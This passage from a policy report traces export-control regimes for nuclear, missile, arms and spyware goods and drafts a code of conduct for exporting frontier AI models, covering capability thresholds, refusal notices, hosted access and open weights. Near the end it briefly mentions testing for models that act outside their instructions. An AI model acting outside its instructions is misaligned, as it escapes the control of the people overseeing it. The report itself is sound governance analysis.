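Supporters reasonably argued that some inspection was better than none, since India would have kept its weapons anyway. But the exception made it harder to hold other suppliers to the rule. China went on to supply more reactors to Pakistan, another nuclear-armed state outside the NPT, claiming that an agreement from before it joined the group covered them. The United States gained little commercially. By 2025 no American company had started building a reactor in India, partly because an Indian law made suppliers liable for accidents.

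The United States changed how it interprets the Missile Technology Control Regime's rules without the other members' agreement. The regime's highest category covers any drone that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, because a drone of that size could deliver a nuclear weapon. The MQ-9 Reaper, an American drone that armed forces use for surveillance and air strikes, easily exceeds both thresholds. The United States proposed looser rules for slower drones in 2018 but could not get a consensus. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*, the United States announced in July 2020 that it would treat certain drones that fly no faster than 800 km an hour as belonging to the lower category.

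The official justification was that the guidelines had always allowed exceptions. "A 'presumption of denial' is not a prohibition," according to the statement in New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports Under the MTCR*. This is a correct reading of the guidelines, but a presumption that is set aside for a whole class of products is no longer very strong.

The State Department went further on September 15, 2025, announcing that it would review exports of large drones the way it reviews fighter jet exports. Reuters (2025) reports that the change opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9s. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* quotes a factsheet that presents the policy as building on the 2020 change and a Biden administration memorandum. Administrations of both parties had therefore moved in the same direction.

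American refusals had not kept armed drones out of the Gulf. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates bought them from China while the United States held back, as the payoff example would predict when a capable supplier stays outside the regime. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* argues for more radical reform, on the grounds that supplying allies with better missiles and drones is part of the solution to present threats. The drawback is that the United States decided alone which products the rule no longer fitted. Russia and Turkey are also members, and either could do the same for a missile it wants to sell.

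### How the EU code became law

The European Union's rules on arms exports changed from a political promise to a legal duty. The EU's 15 member countries at the time adopted the EU Code of Conduct on Arms Exports in June 1998. It contained an early version of the eight criteria for judging applications and a procedure for handling refusals.

Suppose Sweden refuses to license armored vehicles for a foreign police force. Under the code, Sweden sends the other members a notice with its reasons. If an Italian company applies within three years to make essentially the same sale, Italy must consult Sweden before deciding. Italy can still approve the sale, but it has to explain its decision to Sweden in detail. Under Wassenaar, Italy could approve the sale first and send a notice weeks later.

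The consultation discourages undercutting slightly, because Italian officials have to defend the sale to colleagues they will meet again, who may have intelligence about the buyer that Italy lacks. They don't have to defend it in public, because the notices and consultations are confidential. Italy might also avoid the procedure by deciding that its vehicles differ enough from the Swedish ones.

Member states gradually supplemented the code with yearly reports on their exports, a guide to interpreting the criteria and a central database of refusals. By 2005 their officials had agreed on the text of a binding version, but member states took more than three years to adopt it, largely because France linked its adoption to lifting the arms embargo on China. They adopted it as the Common Position in December 2008, during France's EU presidency. The new text also covered brokers, goods in transit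 and electronic transfers of software and technology.

Several conditions probably helped the code become legally binding. The members already belonged to a union with a common legal system, and their export officials met regularly. Over ten years, governments had learned that they could consult each other and still keep the final say. Many European weapons contain parts from several countries, so manufacturers had an interest in similar rules. Charities and members of parliament could use the yearly reports to ask why one country had approved exports that its neighbor would not.

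Each member still judges the risk for itself and so keeps control over individual sales. When Germany stopped arms sales to Saudi Arabia in 2018, Britain and France, both EU members at the time, were free to continue. The delivery figures discussed earlier do not clearly show that the legal change made exporters more cautious.

### The attempt to control hacking tools

Software is harder to put on an export control list than a missile is, because the same technique can break into a computer or help to protect it. Wassenaar's members found this out after they decided in December 2013 to control spyware. European companies had been selling it to governments that used it against dissidents, including in Bahrain and Ethiopia, and Britain proposed a new entry for "intrusion software."

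The entry defined intrusion software as software designed to escape detection or defeat a device's protections that also either extracts or alters data, or changes a program's normal course so that it runs an outsider's instructions. The entry covered the equipment and programs used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software, along with the technology needed to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself. If it had, a traveler with an infected phone might have become an exporter by crossing a border.

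The last part caused most of the trouble. Security researchers often show that a flaw is real by writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Explaining the exploit to the company that must fix the flaw can mean sending technology for developing intrusion software. A researcher in Boston might have needed a license to report a flaw to engineers in Berlin.

BIS published a draft U.S. rule in May 2015. It would have required a license for every destination except Canada, with a presumption of denial for tools with certain features, including zero-day exploits, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker. BIS received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Google warned that it might need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licenses. Under the deemed-export rule, a security team in California could have needed a license to discuss a flaw with a foreign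 colleague in the same room.

The European Union had applied the same entry since the end of 2014 with much less protest. European researchers faced no deemed-export rule, and the American draft offered fewer exceptions than usual. The outcry was therefore partly about how the United States planned to apply the entry, though the wording was also too broad.

That summer BIS effectively withdrew the draft by promising to write another. In 2016 the United States asked the other Wassenaar members to remove the technology control, but not all of them agreed. The US delegation now included security researchers such as Katie Moussouris, who later reviewed the Amazon report on Fable, and it had more success with a narrower request. In December 2017 the members agreed to exempt the exchange of technology for reporting flaws and responding to attacks, and they clarified that ordinary software updates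 were not covered.

BIS published a new rule in October 2021 that took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original entry. It included a license exception for most cybersecurity exports. Companies still need a license for many sales to governments in countries of concern to the United States, and for some sales to private buyers in countries such as China and Russia. The rule depends more on the customer than on what the software does, because defenders and spyware companies often use the same methods.

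The control has had some effect where national authorities were willing to enforce it. In July 2015 hackers published the internal files of Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, including records of its dealings with Sudan and Ethiopia. Italy revoked the company's general export license the following spring. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of the FinFisher group, whose companies were already insolvent, with selling spyware to Turkey without a license. In both cases the authorities acted years after the sales, following leaks or outside investigations.

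### Two codes for surveillance technology

The next international effort focused on end users instead of technical definitions. On March 30, 2023, the United States and more than 20 other countries released a code of conduct on export controls and human rights. The text, which Australia's foreign ministry publishes as *Code of Conduct for Enhancing Export Controls of Goods and Technology*, commits them to "make efforts to ensure" that their laws can control exports to users who might commit serious abuses. They also promise to share information about risks, seek assurances from buyers and meet regularly.

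The code has no product list, no requirement to report license refusals, and no provision for governments to consult before one undercuts another. Members can discuss worrying license applications at their meetings, but they face no consequence under the code for approving one. Israel, Italy and Greece, which had all been important to the spyware trade, are not among the early supporters named in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Linked with Human Rights Concerns in New Initiative*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) doubted that the two-page code would have a measurable effect on American exporters.

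According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. and International Partners Adopt New Code of Conduct for Export Controls* (2023), the United States amended its export regulations at the same time as the code was adopted, adding an express reference to protecting human rights. BIS can rely on that language when it adds a foreign company to the Entity List. Unlike the code, the amendment is enforceable, but BIS didn't need the code to make the amendment and had already listed the spyware companies NSO Group and Candiru in 2021.

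Britain and France began a separate project in 2024, the Pall Mall Process, on commercial tools for breaking into phones and computers. In April 2025 it produced a voluntary code for governments, *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025). Many of the code's commitments apply only "where applicable and as appropriate," but its section on exports is fairly specific. Supporters agree that their licensing officials should consider the risk of repression, and that a license should name one end user and a defined lawful purpose.

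The same provision adds that controls should not impose "undue market restrictions" on states or hinder legitimate security work. A government with an active spyware industry could cite that clause to justify a questionable sale.

The Pall Mall code also uses governments' power as customers. Supporters agree to explore ways to exclude irresponsible companies from public contracts and penalize people who profit from misuse. Exclusion from contracts could matter more than licensing, because police and intelligence agencies are the main buyers of this software. A company that risks losing large Western customers has a commercial reason to refuse sales to a small, repressive customer.

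Twenty-seven countries now support the code, including Hungary, Poland and Greece, which have had spyware scandals, and the United States, the market's largest source of investors. Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*, reports that Israel and India remain outside, although companies in both supply these tools, and that Spain is also absent. According to British intelligence, about 100 countries have bought such tools.

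Some human rights lawyers think the process does harm. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN special rapporteur, told Panagiotopoulos that it moves governments "from a denialism of use to an embrace of use." A code describing responsible spyware may make buying it look respectable. The alternative view is that governments were already buying spyware and had never had to explain under what conditions.

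In November 2026 the process added guidelines for companies, which carry no penalties. *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026) reports that, under the guidelines, sellers and investors should vet customers, build in technical safeguards, and stop sales and support where serious misuse is a credible risk. Representatives of 43 countries attended the conference, but only 14 governments endorsed the text, and 15 of the 27 supporters of the 2025 code did not. Greece was one of those that did not endorse it, according to Dnews' *Η Ελλάδα δεν συνυπέγραψε τους διεθνείς κανόνες για το spyware*.

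The final text was a compromise. *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026) cites Access Now, a digital rights group, as saying that civil society groups had asked for stronger checks on customers and for mandatory kill switches, which would let sellers disable tools that customers were misusing.

### Effects on the spyware trade

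The best public survey of the spyware market comes from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Its first edition identified 435 companies, investors and individuals in 42 countries. The second, covering the market through 2024, identified 561 in 46 countries, according to beSpacific's *US investors in spyware firms nearly tripled in 2024* (2025). Some of the increase may come from better research, since these businesses try to stay hidden. More importantly, the data end before the Pall Mall code began, so they can't be used to judge whether it worked. They do show that the 2023 human rights code did not quickly shrink the market.

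The number of American investors in the trade rose from 11 in 2023 to 31 in 2024, while Washington was promoting restraint. A Lawfare article welcomes the increase, arguing that it will give the United States more influence over companies that depend on American investors. That could happen, but investors' influence helps only if the government is prepared to use it, and investors also gain when the companies sell more.

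Middlemen make export licensing easier to avoid. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) examines the brokers and resellers that connect spyware companies with customers. *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) describes several of its findings. The Israeli company Quadream set up a reseller in 2017 to promote its product abroad and get around EU export controls. Bangladesh bought Predator spyware in 2021 through two intermediaries, one of them a Swiss company operating from the British Virgin Islands. If the license names the reseller as the buyer, officials may never learn who will use the product. The Pall Mall code's advice to license exports only to a specific end user would address this problem if governments followed it.

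Companies can also move to countries with looser rules. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Indo-Pacific Could Shape Control of the Growing Spyware Market* attributes the spread of suppliers in India, Malaysia and Singapore partly to tighter regulation elsewhere, especially in Europe. None of the three supports the Pall Mall code.

Penalties from a single large market have had more visible effects than either code. Being on the Entity List cuts a company off from American components and software, and NSO evidently found this damaging. Panagiotopoulos (2026) reports in *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* that the company spent at least $7.6 million between 2020 and 2024 on lobbying in the United States to reverse the restrictions. Shortly after the 2021 listings, the Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported that Israel had cut the number of countries where its companies could sell cyber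 tools from 102 to 37. The timing suggests that American pressure had an effect, although Israel also faced public anger in several friendly countries.

In December 2025 the US Treasury lifted sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa, the group behind the Predator spyware. An official told Reuters that all three had shown that they had taken steps to separate from the company (*Trump Administration Removes Spyware-linked Execs From Sanctions List*, 2025). If that is accurate, the sanctions partly achieved their purpose by giving managers a reason to leave.

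The US government also buys spyware. According to Panagiotopoulos (2026), *How Little We Know About Spyware Makers' Government Ties*, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement signed a $2 million contract with the spyware company Paragon in 2024 and reactivated it in 2025. By then, Paragon was involved in a scandal in Italy over the targeting of journalists and activists. Italy supports the Pall Mall code, but an Italian official reportedly admitted that the intelligence services had authorized the software's use against some of the targets, according to Freedom House's *How the Pall Mall Process Can Help Combat Commercial Spyware Abuse*.

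In the payoff example, Northland and Southland gain only profit from the trade. Real governments also want the spyware for themselves, and foreign sales help pay for its development. Governments therefore have a security reason as well as a commercial one to keep the companies in business.

The Pall Mall code may still have influenced some governments. Alexandra Paulus, a researcher at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, says that drafting it started debates inside governments that had never discussed their use of these tools. Britain and France run quarterly workshops for the signatories. In March 2026 SIPRI published a guide to licensing the tools, *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Brockmann 2026), to help the code's supporters carry it out.

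Outsiders have no reliable way to tell which governments have changed their licensing decisions. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center told Starks that countries were taking steps at home, but that there was no coherent way to track them and no real reporting mechanism. The code doesn't require supporters to tell each other which licenses they have refused, as EU members do, so a government may not know that it is undercutting another. Paulus thinks governments are unlikely to accept an accountability mechanism voluntarily, because many of those with smaller militaries and intelligence agencies regard these tools as important to their security.

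## Whether a code of conduct could govern exports of AI models

No international agreement sets terms for exporting an AI model or for cutting off its foreign users. Governments have made agreements on related subjects, such as developers' safety tests and the supply of chips, and a code for models could borrow from them.

### What governments have agreed so far

The Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large industrial democracies, published a code for AI developers in October 2023, five months after starting work on it at a summit in Hiroshima. The Japanese foreign ministry's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists 11 voluntary actions. Under the code, developers should test models before release for dangers such as help with hacking or weapons of mass destruction. They should also store model weights securely and share evaluation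 reports with each other and, where appropriate, with public authorities. None of the actions covers sales to foreign customers or government decisions to block them.

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, counts 49 jurisdictions that endorse the code. Since February 2025, developers have also been able to report how they follow it by answering a common set of questions. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, publishes the answers. The G7 updated this reporting scheme in May 2026. But Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the leaders' texts from the Évian summit in June did not mention the Hiroshima process. The leaders met three days after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic.

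Some governments have started coordinating export controls outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia can block changes. During 2024 Britain, France, Canada and Japan introduced national controls on quantum computers and some chip technology, and the United States followed that September with a rule that favors countries adopting the same controls. This method would suit AI models, since each government can change its own law without Russia's consent. But none of these controls covers model weights. An American chip policy from January 2026 does restrict the transfer of weights indirectly. National Law Review reports that cloud companies receiving H200 chips under the policy must commit not to transfer the weights of models trained on those chips.

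Pax Silica, a group that the United States launched in December 2025, is mainly about supply chains. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists its subjects as minerals, energy, semiconductors, manufacturing and AI infrastructure. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that 25 parties had signed the group's declaration by August 2026, and that 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI, which commits them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the declaration as non-binding and notes that it introduces no new semiconductor policies. Members have no common list of controlled models and no procedure for handling export refusals.

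Gulf News' *Pax Silica* (2026) claims that members get preferred access to frontier AI systems and that outsiders face tighter controls, but events in 2026 don't support the claim about preferred access. Citizens of Britain, Japan and South Korea, all founding members, lost access to Fable in June along with everyone else. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) records that the EU joined on June 25, when Fable was still switched off. In November, BIS introduced new chip license requirements for five countries, including Singapore, another founder.

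The United States and China announced an AI dialogue in September 2026. It would cover risks and benefits and include a channel for communicating about incidents, according to the two governments' statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). When the presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). Neither government has announced anything about selling or publishing models.

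### A minimum draft

A code on transfers would need at least seven commitments. The commitments on refusals and undercutting follow older export regimes, and the last follows Article 10 of the EU's rules on arms.

| Subject | Minimum commitment |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Members control a model if agreed tests show that it adds substantially to what attackers can already get elsewhere |
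| Test results | The home government gives other members the results before a covered model's first foreign release |
| Refusal notices | A member that refuses a transfer tells the others within 30 days who asked, for which model, and why it refused |
| Undercutting | For three years, no member approves an equivalent transfer to that buyer without first consulting the member that refused |
| Hosted access | Providers identify their large customers, watch for abuse and keep the ability to cut customers off |
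| Open weights | Developers finish the tests before publishing weights, and publication counts as a transfer to every country |
| Commercial reasons | Revenue may not justify a transfer that fails the risk test |

### Setting the threshold

In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026), a government relations strategist, distinguishes two ways to decide which models to control. Under an incremental-risk approach, a government acts only if a model lets an adversary do materially more than it could with the alternatives. Under a capability-based approach, it acts if a model has a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. Hoefer thinks there are serious arguments for both. The incremental approach rests on the argument from foreign availability. The capability-based approach rests on the argument that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread,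 so a government that waits for proof that a model offers something new may act too late.

The draft uses the incremental approach because the other approach would cover nearly every frontier model, including some that Chinese developers give away. The weakness of this approach is that members don't fully control what their code covers. If a laboratory in a country that had never joined, such as China, published a model as capable as Cedar, the closed model from the earlier example, the code would no longer cover Cedar. This is reasonable if attackers can use the published model instead.

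Hoefer also doubts that agencies have the knowledge to apply the incremental approach, which requires them to keep up with models worldwide. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American testing center CAISI have shown that two governments can at least run the same tests. In their joint assessment, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for the best earlier open-weight model.

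The scores are less exact than they look. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that Kimi K3's overall cyber score rests on this one test of 41 tasks. If each task were scored pass or fail, a score of 32% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points in either direction, so a 30% threshold could not reliably separate the two models. Members of the code could add tasks and other tests, but each addition would take time and give developers more reason to complain about delay.

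Another government could check the result for an open-weight model by downloading it and repeating the tests. For a closed model, it would depend on the developer, which might submit a weaker version than the one it planned to sell. Testers could record a digital fingerprint of the weights and compare it with the fingerprint of the copy a foreign buyer received. This would be harder with hosted access, because a provider can replace the model on its servers without the customer noticing.

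### Sharing results and refusals

The Hiroshima code already encourages developers to give their evaluation reports to public authorities. The draft goes further by requiring governments to pass results to each other, and the United States might find that difficult. Conner asked whether the unpublished American review framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a British laboratory might have to accept American results that it can't reproduce.

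Governments could share a score and a short description, which would be enough to show whether a model crossed the threshold, and leave working attack code with the testers. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) goes beyond sharing results and proposes a common testing and evaluation framework for frontier models that would come out of the UN's talks on AI. Tanner and colleagues report that in July 2026 a Chinese government research academy invited organizations around the world to pool their evaluation methods and benchmarks.

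A government can issue a refusal notice only if its law requires a license, and model weights are not on the control lists of the United States, the EU or Britain. Members would first have to add an entry to their national lists, as the like-minded countries did for quantum computers. When a provider refuses a customer hosted access, it usually does not tell any official. The code could require providers to report refusals, but only those based on a serious security concern, because a list of every closed account would be useless.

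Members could not easily check that another member had reported every refusal. But a buyer refused in one country often applies in the next, and the second government could ask about earlier refusals. The notices would also help governments that never planned to undercut anyone, because those governments would learn which organizations were trying to buy dangerous capabilities.

### Who could undercut whom

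Under the draft, officials would have to decide when two models are equivalent. Two developers' models have different weights and somewhat different abilities, so a rule that covered only identical items would never apply. Suppose the United States refuses to send Cedar's weights to a foreign police force, and the force then asks a French developer for a model that does almost as well on the agreed tests. If both models are over the threshold, France should treat the requests as equivalent and consult the United States before deciding. If the French model falls just below the threshold, France can approve the sale without consulting the United States.

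A more serious limitation is that American allies have few advanced models to sell. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a Center for a New American Security index in which the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI and produce all fifty top-ranked models. National Law Review calls France's Mistral the only developer elsewhere that observers consistently describe as near the frontier. A rule against undercutting among allies would therefore restrain very few sales today. Chinese suppliers are the best able to replace American models, and China would gain customers by staying out of the code.

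The June restriction gave some idea of that gain. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that it helped AI developers elsewhere, particularly in Asia. The paper also says that the best Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable does but are unlikely to match Mythos soon. If a code covered only abilities as advanced as Mythos's, Chinese developers would have fewer substitutes ready to sell, though probably not for long.

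### Hosted access and published weights

Hosted access suits a code well because the provider can end it. Anthropic switched off Fable within five hours of receiving the letter, whereas a government can't take back a missile after licensing its export. A member could therefore approve foreign access, see how customers behave and withdraw approval if necessary. The member could also focus on heavy users, as BIS did with its November 2026 limit on rented computing power.

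Other members can't see a provider's records, but they could test its checks. British officials, for example, might open an account in the name of a fictitious company, ask for a large volume of access, and see whether the provider asks who owns the company. Governments would have to agree to such tests in advance, and providers might resent them. A provider outside the code would save the cost of the checks and could advertise its privacy to customers who dislike being checked.

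A code of conduct could govern open-weight models only until the developer publishes them. A member could delay publication until its testers had finished and forbid it if the model was too dangerous. The United States would have to reverse its policy to accept this, since its export regulations exempt published software and its framework reportedly exempts open models. American courts might also treat a ban on publishing weights as a restriction on speech, as some did with limits on publishing encryption source code.

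Some control over a large open model is still possible after publication. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it, which few small users have. Woodward and Rogoyski discuss a letter in which the Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and member companies, says that most users will reach models of that size through cloud companies, which can check customers, keep logs and limit the rate of use. A code could apply the hosted-access commitments to cloud companies that run open models above the threshold. It wouldn't cover a foreign army with its own data center, and it would become less useful as developers found ways to run equally capable models on fewer chips.

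### Keeping revenue out of the decision

Governments could easily agree that revenue must not excuse a dangerous transfer, but a breach would be hard to prove, as it is under Article 10. A code could instead prohibit conduct that outsiders can see. Members might promise not to take a share of the revenue from transfers they license, and not to make approval depend on investment in their own economy. The United States has used both kinds of terms for chips, so it would give up the most. Members might also publish a short risk finding for each approved transfer of weights, leaving out the buyer's name where necessary. A government that described a model as dangerous in one finding and harmless in the next would then have to explain the difference.

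Commercial interests can also favor restriction. In July 2026, after reports that the United States might limit access to Chinese open-weight models, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies published a statement defending open weights. Woodward and Rogoyski report that OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite case in Washington that week. Closed-model developers may sincerely believe that open models are dangerous, but they would also gain customers if governments restricted their free competitors. Nvidia sells chips to the people who run open models. The rule on commercial reasons would have to cover refusals that protect a domestic company as well as approvals that enrich one.

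### The prospects for agreement

Because there are so few suppliers, a code could cover most frontier models if two governments and perhaps a dozen companies took part, whereas CoCom needed 17 countries to agree on machine tools. Governments can also write a code much faster than a treaty, as the G7 did in 2023. Speed matters because the best open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by three to eight months, so a text that took ten years to negotiate would describe obsolete models. Members could put the threshold in an annex and revise it twice a year.

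The main obstacle to a code of conduct is that the two leading suppliers, the United States and China, want different things. According to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), President Trump told Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. President Xi has urged countries to use open-source AI and proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of large developing economies. Chinese developers gain users and influence abroad by offering free models, so China would lose a commercial advantage if it promised to withhold the best ones.

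China could still have reasons to accept limits. Woodward and Rogoyski say that Beijing might itself restrict its companies' models if attackers used them against Chinese interests. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), from GCSP, a security policy institute in Geneva, argues that the major powers are beginning to agree about AI's most catastrophic risks, although they compete over almost everything else.

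That agreement would support a much narrower code than the one drafted here. The United States and China both have reason to keep a model that could design a pathogen away from terrorists, and to test for models that act outside their instructions. But they can't jointly deny military advantages to an adversary, because each regards the other as the adversary. Bessent told CNBC that an American lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Allies could agree on a code to keep military capabilities from China, but that code would leave out China itself, the main alternative supplier. A single code is therefore unlikely to serve both purposes. It looks more achievable to have a short agreement with China on testing and incidents and a stricter one among allies on transfers.

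Wassenaar could not easily host either agreement, because Russia would have to consent and China is not a member. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a paper about limiting the computing power used for AI, describes Wassenaar's voluntary approach as a possible starting point where binding agreements are not yet feasible. It concludes that any such arrangement would have to become much stronger to deal with frontier AI.

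### What buyers want from suppliers

The draft so far mostly protects suppliers from each other, but foreign customers had a different complaint in June 2026. President Macron warned about an American off switch at a G7 summit lunch with President Trump and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense institute RUSI, suggested that the letter might be only the first such control. The German Marshall Fund reports that leading voices called the decision an own goal that weakened collective cyber defense, though European and American security specialists continued to trust each other after years of joint work.

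Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still have cut it off in a crisis, so Europe spent billions of dollars on its own system, Galileo, despite being an American ally. Europe has reason to respond the same way to AI controls, but frontier models are harder to duplicate. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. Britain's leading public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts.

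Allied governments are funding AI anyway. The EU aims to mobilize €200 billion, partly for four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each, and in April 2026 Britain launched a £500 million fund for domestic AI companies. But countries often build their national models on foreign ones. The UAE built K2 Think on Alibaba's Qwen, and National Law Review reports that Singapore's main national model also moved to Qwen. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index in which about 70% of projects have a foreign partner, usually an American one. They think most countries should aim for the cheaper goal of running capable models on computers they control, which costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

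Even then, a country would want access to the best models for defending its networks. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent countries negotiate for published criteria, advance consultation, exceptions for allies, and remedies if a supplier cuts them off. These could form an eighth commitment in the code. A member that planned to restrict foreign access would consult the others first. In an emergency, it would act at once and give its reasons within a week. Hospitals, utilities and security agencies in member countries would keep their access unless they themselves posed the danger.

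Such a promise would give allies a reason to join a code that otherwise only limits them. It would also make members less likely to ignore the code, because one that broke the transfer rules could lose its protected access. Allies might reasonably doubt the promise, since the United States could leave a voluntary code as quickly as it sent the letter. American officials would worry that a hostile intelligence service could obtain a protected model through a company in an allied country.

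Poorer countries may object to a suppliers' club because they would be subject to its thresholds and refusals without having helped to decide them, as many were with nuclear exports. India had to wait for an invitation even to Pax Silica. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes concern in India that it had missed the chance to shape semiconductor supply chains. An American ambassador then announced in January 2026 that India would be asked to join, and it signed at a summit the next month.

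The objection has wide support among governments. The UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Secretary-General António Guterres called for guaranteed access for developing countries. China has made a similar appeal. Xi warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices," and 29 countries have signed an agreement to set up a Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization.

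A narrow threshold would partly address this. If the code covered only a few models with exceptional hacking or biological abilities, a Kenyan hospital could use almost any other model without permission. Countries that build no frontier models could also help set the threshold and receive the test results, which would help them judge the models their hospitals and banks use. They would still have no say over individual refusals. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects more broadly that restricting access to models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. This objection is most plausible for powerful models that defenders may need to find flaws before attackers do, and least plausible for a model whose main added ability is designing pathogens.

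### Treaties and company codes

Some researchers want binding institutions instead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes national regulation, an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, and an agreement modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the agreement, countries without approved regulation could not import advanced chips. The paper also proposes that the United States and its allies develop frontier AI through a joint public-private partnership.

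Chips would be easier to control by treaty than model weights, because inspectors can count them in a data center, a few companies make them, and buyers can't copy them. A country that broke the treaty would lose access to chips it needed, a penalty that no voluntary code on models can ensure. But a chip treaty would do little about models that already exist, and China would have to accept inspections while American export controls are pushing it to make its own chips. The United States would have to let foreigners inspect data centers that its military may use. Neither government has shown interest in accepting these terms.

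Under a company code, by contrast, developers could start checking large buyers and reporting serious bypasses without waiting for diplomats, because they control the weights and customer accounts. The EU has gone further by linking a company code to law. According to OECD (2026), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI turns the AI Act's obligations into specific measures on subjects such as safety testing and incident reporting. Developers can follow the code or show that they meet the obligations another way, and the act lets the European Commission fine those that do neither. A post in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* recommends the code's safety chapter as a starting point for global standards.

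The European code applies to models that companies put on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. An American or Chinese company that wants European customers therefore has a commercial reason to meet the code's standards, which gives the EU more influence than its small share of frontier development would. The code doesn't regulate sales from Europe to the rest of the world, so a French developer that sold a model only to a foreign army would not need to follow it.

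Company codes also can't settle the dispute that Macron raised. A developer can promise to screen its customers and warn them about changes to its service, but it can't promise to keep serving them if its own government forbids it. Any lasting guarantee of access would have to come from the governments that send the letters.
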